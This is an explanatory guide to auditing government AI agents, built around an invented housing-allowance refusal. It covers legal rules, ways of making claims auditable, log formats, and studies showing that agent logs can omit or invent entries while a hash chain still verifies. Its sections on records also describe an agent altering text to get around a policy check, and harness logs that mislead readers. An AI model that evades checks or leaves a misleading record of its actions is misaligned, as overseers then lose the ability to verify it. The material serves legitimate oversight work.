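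Responsibility for enforcement may also be split. If one company develops both the model and the agent built on it, the European Commission's AI Office generally supervises that company, while the national regulator still supervises a ministry that only uses the agent.

Even when fully in force, the Act leaves large gaps. It prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so an operator could comply with Article 12 without storing the payroll response that an auditor of Ms Lind's case would need. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since an audit office that examines last year's programme may arrive after the operator has deleted them. Article 86 covers decisions that the deployer makes, so if another ministry runs the agent, the housing authority could argue that it was not the deployer and owes Ms Lind nothing under that article.

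### Whether an agent that only prepares a claim is high-risk

Annex III covers AI systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The Act's preamble mentions housing assistance, so the housing allowance clearly counts as such a benefit. Annex III probably doesn't cover an agent that only orders an income certificate, or a commercial assistant that Ms Lind chooses and runs herself.

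Her government-run agent is a harder case. The operator would say that the agent fills in forms and leaves eligibility to the authority. The test under the Act is the agent's intended purpose, which includes the uses described in the provider's instructions and promotional material. If the website includes a claim that the agent will "check what you qualify for", the operator will find it hard to deny that it evaluates eligibility. An auditor should save a copy of that page.

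Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that don't pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence the decision. A system may qualify if it performs only a preparatory task, and the preamble's examples include indexing files, linking data sources and translating documents. Calculating income is more than preparatory when a rule automatically acts on the result. The agent's figure determined the outcome of Ms Lind's case, so it seems to have materially influenced the decision.

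The exemption never applies if the system carries out profiling, which means automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's economic situation. Adding up three payslips may not count as evaluation, but an agent that scans registers for people who might qualify for something, as Ukraine plans, is much closer to it.

Ms Lind's agent is probably high-risk, but there is a reasonable argument that it isn't. If that argument succeeded, the high-risk rules might cover neither the agent nor the authority's software. The agent would be exempt because it only prepares the claim. The software that refuses the claim compares 1,450 with 1,400 under a rule written entirely by people, and according to the preamble, such systems are not AI.

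A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment, so this is one of the first documents to request once the documentation duty applies. The GDPR and the duty to give reasons still apply, whatever the provider concludes.

### How Britain and Australia differ

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations can now generally make significant automated decisions lawfully if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had any *meaningful* involvement, so a refusal still counts if a clerk approves it without reading it.

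An EU auditor examining Ms Lind's refusal would first ask what authorised the automatic decision. A British auditor would spend more time on whether the safeguards worked. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments are not binding in Britain, although British courts may take them into account, and Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. English law also has no general duty to give reasons, so the British auditor would need to find one in the benefit's own rules or in what fairness requires in that kind of case.

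Australia relies more on general administrative law and internal government standards. For many federal decisions, the people affected can request a statement of the findings, evidence and reasons. The government's technical standard for AI, in a part titled *Enable AI auditing*, requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability". It suggests recording the system version, any changes, who made them and under what authority, but lets agencies choose whether to record inputs and outputs. An Australian agency might therefore know which version of an AI agent handled a claim but not which income figures it received.

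### Turning a promise into a claim that records can settle

Operators also make their own promises. Suppose the website for Ms Lind's agent says, "The agent only uses data you allow." An auditor cannot test this promise as written, because it doesn't specify the permission, the period or the records that would show a breach.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets out what is missing. A claim is *auditable* when it specifies four things:

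- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
- the records required, which the auditor can obtain from named writers
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The idea comes from professional assurance work, in which accountants check that suitable criteria and obtainable evidence exist before they accept a job. The claim "our agent is safe" fails this check before anyone examines the agent's logs.

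An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. The testable version of the claim covers emails with attachments sent in March, under version 3 of a policy that requires a person's prior approval on a separate authorisation server. One email has a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval for it, so the claim is contradicted. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour. The verdict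 on that email is undecidable rather than a violation, because an approval may have existed.

The same method gives the following version of the promise to Ms Lind. The policy details are invented.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Promise | "The agent only uses data you allow" |
| Policy and version | Mandate policy, version 2. Before each register read, the citizen must have approved a mandate that names the register, the type of data and the purpose. The mandate must still be valid at the time of the read |
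| Actions and period | All reads of government registers by the agent for housing allowance applications, 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
| Records and writers | Mandate log, written by the national login service; access logs, written by each register; agent log, written by the agent's software |
| Contradicted | A register's access log shows a read by the agent, and the complete mandate log contains no mandate that covers it |
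| Supported | The access logs demonstrably captured every read, and a valid mandate covered each one |
| Undecidable | Anything else, with the missing record named |
| Beyond these records | Whether citizens understood their mandates, and how the model used the data after reading it |

Ms Lind never approved a mandate for the health register. If that register's log shows that the agent read her file, the claim is contradicted for the whole quarter, however well the other runs went. If staff used the same account as the agent, the auditor may not be able to tell who read the file, in which case the read stays undecidable until another record identifies the reader.

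Supporting a claim requires much more evidence. An agent's own log cannot provide it, because the software may have left out a read that broke the policy. The auditor needs to find out at this stage whether the registers keep logs and whether she can get them. If she cannot, she should rewrite the claim or warn readers that the audit cannot support it.

The testable version is narrower than the promise. It replaces "uses" with "reads" because a register can record a request but not what the model did with the answer. Zhao's email claim also became narrower. An auditor should publish the original promise beside the tested version so that readers don't confuse the two.

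Zhao advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the operator before examining records. An oversight body should consult the operator about which records exist but keep the final say on the rule, since an operator could insist on one it knows it will pass. Zhao's method is new, and the example is a teaching case. Nobody ran an agent or measured how often auditors using the worksheet reach the right verdict.

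The claim about data could be fully supported and Ms Lind would still have lost her allowance, because the agent had permission to read the payroll register but then got the income wrong. The audit therefore needs another claim, such as "every income figure the agent filed that quarter followed the authority's income rule, version 5". The auditor could test this claim against itemised payroll entries and the forms the authority received, and Ms Lind's application alone would contradict it.

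She also has to ask whether the income rule is lawful. Zhao's verdicts concern stated policies, and legal compliance is a separate judgment. Omitting it can ruin an otherwise careful audit, as happened in Australia.

### The question missing from the Robodebt report

Robodebt was a scheme to recover welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with yearly income data from the tax office. When people didn't supply fortnightly figures, its software spread their pay evenly over the period of employment in the tax records.

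Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits until June. If the tax data showed the job as lasting all year, the software would spread her earnings evenly, at 1,000 dollars for each of the year's 26 fortnights. She would then appear to have hidden income while on benefits. The department would demand repayment unless she could show otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

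Richard Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigated after a surge in complaints. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) examined the accuracy of debts, a 10% recovery fee, the letters and website, the difficulty of finding old evidence, and the department's service, training and planning. These were reasonable subjects, and much of the work was good. Glenn found that the letters had omitted the compliance helpline's number and that the website did not clearly explain averaging. The department had never modelled how many debts might be too high. In two case studies, debts of $5,874.53 and $3,777.43 fell to zero after people challenged them.

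Yet Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". That condition hid the main problem, which was that if the department has only a yearly total, it can calculate the average correctly and still get the person's fortnightly income wrong. Glenn examined the system's business rules and found that it calculated debts properly under them, but the report did not resolve whether the law allowed the department to establish a debt that way.

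The investigation's scope included the scheme's "adherence to relevant legislative requirements", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reported that a draft of the Ombudsman's report raised doubts about legality, but the office removed them from the final version. Glenn later told the Royal Commission that he could not reach a clear view either way and had chosen not to comment.

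Officials had made the Ombudsman's task harder. The Department of Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that this use of averaging was unlawful, but did not disclose it at a meeting with his staff in January 2017. It sent the advice in February, along with newer advice that reached a different conclusion and an explanation that the Royal Commission found false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

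The Royal Commission still held the Ombudsman's office responsible for its own choices. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Commission's findings that leaving legality out of the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and that the investigation "did more harm than good". The government could point to an independent inquiry that had found problems with letters and service but had not questioned the scheme's legal basis.

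That impression has lasted. Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote in its summary that the Ombudsman had determined that the scheme met legislative requirements, although Glenn gave evidence that he had made no clear determination.

The next inquiry had the same omission. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) checked whether the departments had carried out the eight recommendations from 2017 and reported "significant progress". Later that year the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law, and the Federal Court ruled against the scheme. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

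In *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, Groves (2025) agrees that the office deserved strong criticism but questions whether its silence on legality was a mistake it was entitled to make. An ombudsman is not a court, and Glenn had conflicting advice, but he had options besides declaring the scheme unlawful or saying nothing. The Royal Commission thought he could have sought outside advice, formally recommended that the department obtain it, or kept the wording in the draft. In Zhao's terms, he could have reported legality as undecidable and said that he lacked independent legal advice on averaging and the instructions behind the 2014 advice.

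The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials have a statutory duty to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman. It also recommended that the Ombudsman's office log its communications with departments under investigation, and that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

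For the housing agent, the auditor should first find out whether the law permits an automatic refusal, whether the agent's income rule matches the statute, and whether the operator could lawfully read each register. She should ask in writing for all legal advice on these points, including drafts and the instructions given to the lawyers. If any of these questions remains unsettled, she should say so on the first page of her report.

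## Obtaining records that can be trusted

Each claim in the audit is listed with the records that would settle it and who writes them. The auditor now has to obtain those records before anyone deletes them and decide how much to trust each one. The second task is harder, because the agent's own software usually produces the fullest record of what the agent did.

### What to request

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose four types of record in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

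| Record type | What it captures | In Ms Lind's case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Exchanges between the citizen and the agent, including approvals and refusals | Her request, any question about the third month, and the summary she saw before the agent applied | What she asked for, and whether she mentioned the back pay |
| Action | A call to another system, at the point where it took effect | The register reads and the application | Which data the agent requested and what it sent |
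| Delegation | One party giving authority to another, with limits | Her mandate, and any handover to a second agent that handles tenancies | Whose authority each action relied on |
| Authorization transition | A change in permissions | The mandate starting, narrowing, expiring or ending early | What the agent could lawfully do at a given moment |

Delegation records matter most when a request passes through several agents. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which contacted an airline's. Without a record of each handover, the user can't tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

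Changes in authorization are easy to forget because a mandate looks like a single document. If Ms Lind withdrew access to the tenancy register at 10:01 and the agent read it at 10:03, her original mandate would make the read look authorized.

The auditor also needs the authority's case file, along with the versions of the model, instructions, tool descriptions and benefit description in use that day. An operator may offer the agent's configuration instead of records of its runs, but as Zhao points out, a configuration can show only what an agent could do. It might show that the agent had access to itemised payroll data, but not whether the agent requested any for Ms Lind.

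The auditor's first letter should ask everyone who holds these records to suspend deletion for the period under audit. It should go to the operator and also to the register owners and the national login service, whose logs may be deleted sooner than the agent's.

### One action record, field by field

The agent's read of the payroll register might produce the following action record. The field names come from the draft's example, and the values are invented.

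| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | act-0317 | The number of this action |
| trace_id | run-58213 | The run, with the same number in all its records |
| parent_id | int-0316 | The interaction record in which Ms Lind asked to apply |
| timestamp | 2026-09-14, 10:02:15 | When the read took place |
| type | action | Which of the four record types this is |
| actor | agent, housing-agent-3 | Who acted |
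| on_behalf_of | user, citizen-2291 | Whose authority the agent used |
| action | api_call, payroll-register, read_income | The kind of call, the system that received it and the operation |
| delegation_chain | citizen-2291, housing-agent-3 | Everyone through whom the authority passed |
| authorization | payroll.read, expires 2026-09-30 | The permission and its end date |

If the record is accurate, the agent read Ms Lind's income on her behalf with a valid permission. The record doesn't help explain the refusal, because it omits the details of the request and the reply. The auditor needs at least two more fields, one showing that the agent requested monthly totals for June to August without itemised payments, and one showing that the register returned 1,250, 1,250 and 1,850 euros. Zhao found a similar gap in another IETF draft, whose minimum fields include the action requested but leave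 out details such as the recipient of an email.

The IETF has not adopted Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft, which expires in March 2027 and has placeholder field names. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a different format with its own mandatory fields. An auditor should therefore specify the information she needs and accept any format that contains it.

The draft is also not entirely clear about who should write an action record. In one passage the agent writes it, but others describe a record made where the action took effect, which in this case would be at the payroll register. The auditor should ask for both records.

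### Scoring a service's records

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines five dimensions on which an auditor can score the records of a run. Suppose Ms Lind's run contained six relevant actions: her approval of the mandate, one read of the population register, one read of the payroll register, two requests to the tenancy register because the first timed out, and the application. The software did not keep the request that timed out, so the records show only five actions.

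| Dimension | Question | Measure | Score for this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions recorded, then the average share of necessary details kept for each | 5 of 6 actions (83%), with 3 of 5 details each (60%) |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the records show, and how much is missing | 4 of 5 phases (80%), with one step missing |
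| Policy checkability | Can anyone determine compliance? | Share of rules that the records can settle | 2 of 3 rules (67%) |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions traceable through every party to the citizen | 4 of 6 actions (67%) |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | A level from 0 to 3 | Level 2 |

The phases here are instruction, mandate, reading, retry and application, and the record is missing the retry. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, changes the text and then gets human approval. If the record contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or changed the text to get around them. The auditor would have the same problem if the housing authority's website had rejected Ms Lind's form twice, the agent had altered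 it each time, and the record showed only the final version.

The three rules are that a mandate covers every read, that the agent files one application per run, and that the income figure excludes back pay. The last rule can't be checked from the records because the software didn't keep the payroll register's reply. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a detail that appears in no record, nobody can decide whether the agent complied, however many other events the log holds. Responsibility is also hard to establish because the timed-out request left no record, and the application went through a contractor's gateway whose log doesn't identify the agent that filed it.

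At integrity level 0, someone could change the records undetected. Level 1 allows new entries but prevents anyone from deleting or reordering old ones. Level 2 links the entries with hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

A service has to reach a minimum on every dimension, so good marks for recording actions can't compensate for an integrity level of 0. Nian and colleagues don't say where to set the minimums, and the auditor should choose hers before she sees any scores. For an allowance that pays someone's rent, she could reasonably insist on a record of every register read and every application. The framework is also fairly untried, since the paper's evidence comes from the researchers' own tools and they have not yet used all five dimensions in a complete audit of a working system.

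The auditor can calculate the first score, five recorded actions out of six, only if she knows that the agent took six. If the agent log is her only source, she will count five actions, find all five in the log and award 100%. She can discover the missing request only from a record kept by someone else, such as the tenancy register's access log.

### Who wrote the record

A *harness* is the software that runs a model's tools and writes the agent log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a person who was not present can check the record a harness leaves. Their title comes from the courtroom principle that a party's account of its own conduct doesn't prove what happened.

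A review of 16 frameworks that developers use to build agents found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept an append-only log, but that same software wrote it. The other thirteen had nothing comparable. A language model did the review and had to cite the file and line of code behind each verdict. A model from a second company reached the same verdict on 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave the remaining one partial credit.

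Records can be incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and requested a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one of the models tested, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs had gaps of this kind. The saved records contained nothing false, but a reader could not tell that anything was missing.

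The same fault could mislead an auditor about Ms Lind's case. Suppose the model had requested itemised payroll entries together with two other items, the harness rejected all three, and the model then used monthly totals instead. The log would contain no sign that the agent had looked for back pay, so an auditor would blame the model or its instructions, even though the harness had discarded the right request.

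Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered agent records with an outside account of the same runs and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. An auditor who has only the agent's record can't tell whether it is misleading.

### How a sealed log can leave out a read

Operators often answer doubts about a log by pointing out that it is "tamper-proof". Usually this means that the log uses a *hash chain*, which works as follows:

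1. The software writes the first entry and calculates a *hash* from it, a short string of characters that changes if the entry changes.
2. It copies this hash into the second entry, then calculates a hash of the second entry as a whole.
3. It carries on in the same way, so each new hash depends on every earlier entry.

If someone later edits the payroll entry in Ms Lind's log, the entry's hash will no longer match the copy in the next entry. But someone with full control of the log could hide the edit by recalculating all the later hashes. An outside party should therefore hold a *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest hash taken at a known time. A digital signature adds evidence of who issued the log.

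Hashes and signatures protect a log entry only after the software writes it. If the agent read Ms Lind's health records and its software never logged the read, the chain would still run from the population register to payroll, then to the tenancy register and the application, with every hash correct and the signature valid.

Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, another programming agent. They gave its log a hash chain, then made the software leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model never produced in 14 more. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

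In a similar teaching example, Zhao describes a signed log that contains three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The discrepancy needs explaining, but it doesn't establish that the agent sent the fourth email. The agent's software may have dropped an entry, the agent may have sent the email by a route that its software doesn't log, or a person may have used the account.

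An auditor who receives a sealed log should ask who holds the checkpoints and when the sealing began. As Nian and colleagues note, a signature added later protects the log only from that point on, and somebody may have changed the entries before then.

### Why careful reading is not enough

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers notice when a log is wrong. They used 14 programming tasks, eight based on real incidents and six from an established benchmark. Five harnesses ran the tasks with models from three companies, producing 364 runs. Language models and human volunteers then read the records and answered questions about them.

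The readers usually identified the fault correctly. On the first set of runs, the three models used the record to name the fault the agent had been working on in 91%, 74% and 81% of cases. None exceeded 17% when given only the finished code. A panel of five people, deciding by majority, got 11 of the 14 tasks right.

The researchers then took 115 records and made one change to a copy of each, either removing a detail, rewriting one or adding something that never happened. They used only changes subtle enough that a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than chance.

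| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Untouched records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human readers, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five untouched records as altered. The human readers missed nearly two-thirds of the changes. Crude tampering would presumably be easier to spot.

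The models also overrated their evidence. Dai and colleagues asked each model to quote the passages behind its answers and to label those that rested on more than the agent's own words. The researchers found that 69%, 41% and 48% of the passages met this standard. The shares based on the models' labels were 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher.

An audit office with 20,000 logs to read could sensibly use a language model to look for the back pay error. But if an agent's closing message to Ms Lind read "I have checked your income against the rules", the model might well treat that sentence as evidence of a check, when it shows only that the agent wrote it.

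### What a second record adds

Dai and colleagues also kept a separate account of each run, which they call a *ledger*. Software outside the harness recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the programs the harness started and the files it changed. A program then compared the ledger with the agent's record and looked for entries that appeared in only one of them.

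In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any runs took place. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. In 84 untouched records, it reported no invented or rewritten material. It correctly reported missing material in 15 of them, where SWE-agent had dropped a tool call.

An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations but at first raised many false alarms. Harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the model, and the comparison has to exempt it. With the exemptions chosen in advance, the test wrongly flagged 37 of 115 untouched records. After the researchers added more exemptions, it wrongly flagged one. An auditor comparing a new agent's log with other records for the first time should expect many such false alarms, and should investigate a few flagged records before reporting any.

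Where the second record is made also matters. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The false result also entered the record of the model's messages, so comparing the two accounts revealed nothing. The part of the ledger that monitored the computer itself had logged the failure, and this exposed all 11 cases. If the housing agent's software garbled a payroll reply before passing it to the model, the model supplier's copy would contain the same garbled figure, so the auditor would need to go back to the payroll register.

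The supplier's copies are still useful if an auditor suspects that the operator changed its logs later. For the 84 runs in the strictest test, Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. An auditor can ask an operator to retrieve its copies in the same way, provided the supplier still has them.

The study covered programming tasks limited to seven minutes each, and the researchers built the ledger themselves. A public service already has some equivalent records, such as register access logs, the login service's list of mandates and the applications the authority received. These records are likely to be less complete than a purpose-built ledger. A register may log that the agent read Ms Lind's income without keeping the figures it returned, so detection rates for this kind of work would probably be lower than in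 the study.

### Three conditions for relying on the records

According to Zhao, an auditor needs three things before she can report that records support a claim about everything an agent did: independent coverage of every action, approval tied to the exact action, and a test of completeness separate from the test of integrity.

The case for independent coverage rests on comparing two possible worlds. Take the claim that a valid mandate covered every register read in Ms Lind's run:

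1. The agent log shows three reads, and a mandate covers each of them.
2. In the first world, the agent made only these reads, so the claim is true.
3. In the second world, the agent also read her health records without a mandate and left this out of its log, so the claim is false.
4. The log is identical in both worlds. Any method that uses only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both.
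5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable".

The health register's access log would show whether the agent had read that register. To report that the evidence supports the claim that the agent stayed within its mandate, the auditor needs records that would reveal *any* read outside it. She therefore has to request access logs from every register the agent's credentials could open, including those outside its mandate. In the next stage of the audit, she matches their entries with the agent's log.

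The argument depends on Zhao's assumptions that the agent and its operating team may leave out actions but never record ones that did not happen, and that independent writers are accurate. The first assumption is generous, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness invent a sentence. Matching records in both directions helps catch inventions as well as omissions. The auditor should also check that the writers are independent, because administrators who run both the agent and the payroll register may be able to edit both logs. The auditor should ask who can change or delete entries in each system, and get each export directly from the team that runs that system.

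The second condition concerns approval. Suppose the agent shows Ms Lind a summary, she presses "Yes, send it", and the agent's software logs a confirmation. The log is the agent's account of her approval and may not include what was on the screen. So the auditor again can't tell whether Ms Lind approved the form or the software recorded an approval she never gave.

Zhao proposes that a separate system record the approval together with the details that matter. The national login service could store Ms Lind's approval with a hash of the completed form. If the agent later changed the income figure, the form it submitted would have a different hash and her approval would not cover it. One approval can cover several related actions, such as three named register reads for one application. This may work better than asking her to confirm every step, since people who have to click "yes" repeatedly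 tend to stop reading.

Even a perfect record of Ms Lind's approval doesn't show what she understood. She might have genuinely approved the wrong figure, 1,450 euros, because it looked official and she didn't know that back pay was excluded.

The third condition is needed because a hash chain doesn't reveal entries that were never logged. Verifying a signature tests only whether anyone changed the entries. To test whether any are missing, an auditor has to use a record that the agent doesn't write. Outside checkpoints don't remove this need, because the outside party would hold the hash of a log that already lacked the health read.

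### What to keep, for how long and who may read it

Better records require few computing resources. Nian and colleagues describe a system that checks and logs each tool call before it runs. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, whereas a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply. In Dai and colleagues' strictest test, the ledger needed to be only slightly larger than the records it checked, although the version they stored was 2.78 times the size.

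Privacy is the more serious problem. Ms Lind may tell the agent that she has left a violent partner, or that an illness reduced her hours. Her conversation could reveal more about her than the application form does, and the housing authority does not need most of that information. But the ombudsman may need the record of the conversation. If she typed "some of August was back pay" and the agent ignored it, the operator is more clearly at fault than if she had not mentioned the back pay.

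One reasonable arrangement would be to treat different records differently:

| Record | How long to keep it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandates, action records and software versions | Until appeals have closed and auditors have finished with that year | Ms Lind, audit staff and oversight bodies |
| Register replies | The same period, but only the figures the agent used | The same people |
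| Conversation and any reasoning trace | A shorter period, extended if she complains or appeals | Ms Lind, and an examiner with a recorded reason |

Records in the first two rows would often be kept longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum, and the operator would need to justify the extra time under data protection law. The short period in the last row is a problem for audit offices, which tend to arrive late. They could ask the operator to keep full records of a small sample of runs, perhaps 500 of the 20,000, selected as they happen. The selection has to be random and automatic, because an operator that chose the runs itself could leave out the embarrassing ones.

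Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest keeping sensitive content out of the shared record. An action record could contain a hash of the payroll reply, while the reply itself stays in a protected store. If the record must include the content, the operator could encrypt it so that only a particular auditor can read it.

A hash can confirm that a payroll reply is the original, but it can't restore a deleted one. If the software hashes a monthly income alone, someone could easily work out the income by hashing every plausible amount until one matched. To prevent this, the software should add a long random value to the income before hashing it, and store that value separately.

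The shared run number is itself a privacy risk. It lets an auditor connect Ms Lind's application with each register read, but anyone else who obtained several registers' logs could do the same. One of Kühlewind and Birkholz's alternatives is a different identifier for each service. The auditor would then need the table that links the identifiers, so she should find out who holds it. Even a record that contains only a hash shows that an interaction took place at that time, which could be sensitive if the service was a domestic violence helpline.

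Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the fields needed to reach a verdict. That works well for checking a claim fixed in advance, but an auditor looking for mistakes nobody has anticipated will want more. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between detailed records and data minimisation, but don't claim to have resolved it.

Practical guidance differs on what an audit trail should provide. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), written for the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, advises state and local agencies that build agents for non-experts. One of its four principles is to "Create an Accessible Audit Trail". Guidance for large technology companies tends to emphasise detailed, tamper-protected logs of inputs, tool calls and results. It also treats the logs as a target for attackers, because they hold so much sensitive information in one place.

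A service could reasonably keep a protected log for examiners and also give the citizen a plain list of actions. Ms Lind's list might read: "Payroll register: monthly totals for June, July and August. Average income submitted: 1,450 euros." She was the person most likely to know about the 600 euros and could have spotted the mistake the same day. However, the list would come from the operator's software, so an auditor would still have to check it against the registers.

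Cressman accepts that small teams may not be able to meet every goal. Under the playbook, they should start with the elements that matter most for their agent's risks, document what they can't address and why, and plan how to close the gaps. An auditor should request that documentation early. If it shows that the operator never stored payroll replies, she will know before opening any logs that she has to get the back pay figures from the payroll register.

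## Checking what personal data the agent used

The operator of Ms Lind's agent promised that it "only uses data you allow". Once the records have arrived, the auditor can test how the agent handled personal data in five steps:

1. List every data source the agent could reach.
2. List what it actually read.
3. Compare both lists with the mandates.
4. Ask whether each item was necessary, up to date and correctly understood.
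5. Trace where the data went next.

An audit that stopped after the third step would miss cases where an agent stayed within its mandate but read more data than the task required or misinterpreted what it read.

### Available, retrieved and decisive data

An operator might write in a summary that a run "used payroll, tenancy and population data". That could mean that the agent had access to the data, that it fetched them, or that the data changed the outcome.

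Suppose the payroll register can supply either monthly totals or a list of individual payments. In Ms Lind's run, the agent retrieved the monthly totals but never requested the list, although it was available. The agent also retrieved her tenancy record, but the authority refused her on income alone, based on the monthly totals.

| Fact | Evidence needed | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| The data was available | The permissions each register owner gave the agent's account, confirmed by a trial read of a fictitious person | Whether the agent ever used the access |
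| The agent retrieved it | The register's access log, including the fields requested and returned | Whether the data reached the model or only the software around it |
| It affected the outcome | The form the authority received, the authority's rule, and a replay with that item changed or removed | The effect in a run that nobody can replay |

The effect of a data item is easiest to establish where a fixed rule applies, since anyone can compare a different income with the 1,400-euro threshold. For the model's own steps, the auditor needs to replay the run several times with the item and several times without it, because the output can vary even with the same data.

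To establish what data the agent could access, the auditor should get the account's permissions from the register owners. The operator's list of tools only describes what the developers intended the agent to use. The agent's account may also have access to other registers, perhaps because an earlier service used the same account.

In October 2026, Estonia's National Audit Office began auditing how human staff at the Financial Intelligence Unit, which deals with money laundering, use state databases. According to Daily Baltic's *National Audit Office begins audit of FIU data requests* (2026), the office will check whether the unit's queries match its regulations, whether staff access is managed properly at both the unit and the state databases, and whether anyone can check the queries afterwards. The report is due in the third quarter of 2027.

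### How X-Road records an exchange

Estonia's public bodies exchange personal data over X-Road, which the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS) develops. Each organisation connects through a gateway called a Security Server. If Ms Lind's agent worked in Estonia, its payroll request would go from the operator's server to the payroll register's server, and the reply would return the same way. The sending server signs each message with its organisation's key, so the signature identifies the organisation but not the employee or program behind the request.

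By default the log holds the whole message, according to X-Road's security documentation, so the logged payroll reply would include the 1,850 euros. But an administrator can stop the server from storing message contents, either entirely or for selected systems. According to NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7*, a log that holds only message headers can't be verified later or serve as evidence. Another setting turns logging off completely. An auditor should find out which setting each server used during the quarter.

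She can't read the logs directly. NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained* states that no external party has access to the message log and that any check requires manual work by the server's administrator. She would have to ask the operator and each register owner for extracts.

### What Estonia's data tracker shows and omits

Since 2017, citizens have been able to check more easily which public bodies have looked at their data, using the data tracker (*Andmejälgija*) on the state portal eesti.ee. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker*, each participating register builds its own connection, following a common specification. When a citizen opens the tracker, it queries the connected registers and displays their log entries about her together. Register owners also get an application that lets internal auditors monitor queries.

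Participation is voluntary, and the tracker covers 22 databases. In November, Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reported that the government had approved a bill that would extend it to about 300, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service. Parliament has not yet passed the bill. The July draft, *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2026) (roughly, "Act amending the Public Information Act and other acts"), would make joining compulsory from January 2028 for most databases connected to X-Road. Citizens could see entries for three years, or less if a register's rules set a shorter period.

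Even then, the tracker would not give a complete overview, as Sepp, Aas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, the memorandum that explains the draft law. For instance, bodies can withhold entries during a criminal investigation and release them when the restriction ends.

Lookups inside a single system are another gap. The Finance Ministry's IT centre (RmIT) pointed out in *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele* (2025) that officials process far more personal data inside their systems than over X-Road. It also described institutions that keep a full copy of another body's register and refresh it daily. If the housing agent read such a copy, the original register would log the daily refresh but not the agent's lookup of Ms Lind's data.

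Agencies also send each other some data without a query. Estonia's tax board sends people's employment status to the health insurance fund, Tervisekassa, which complained in *Tähelepanekud eelnõu osas* (2026) that the draft didn't make clear who should log such transfers.

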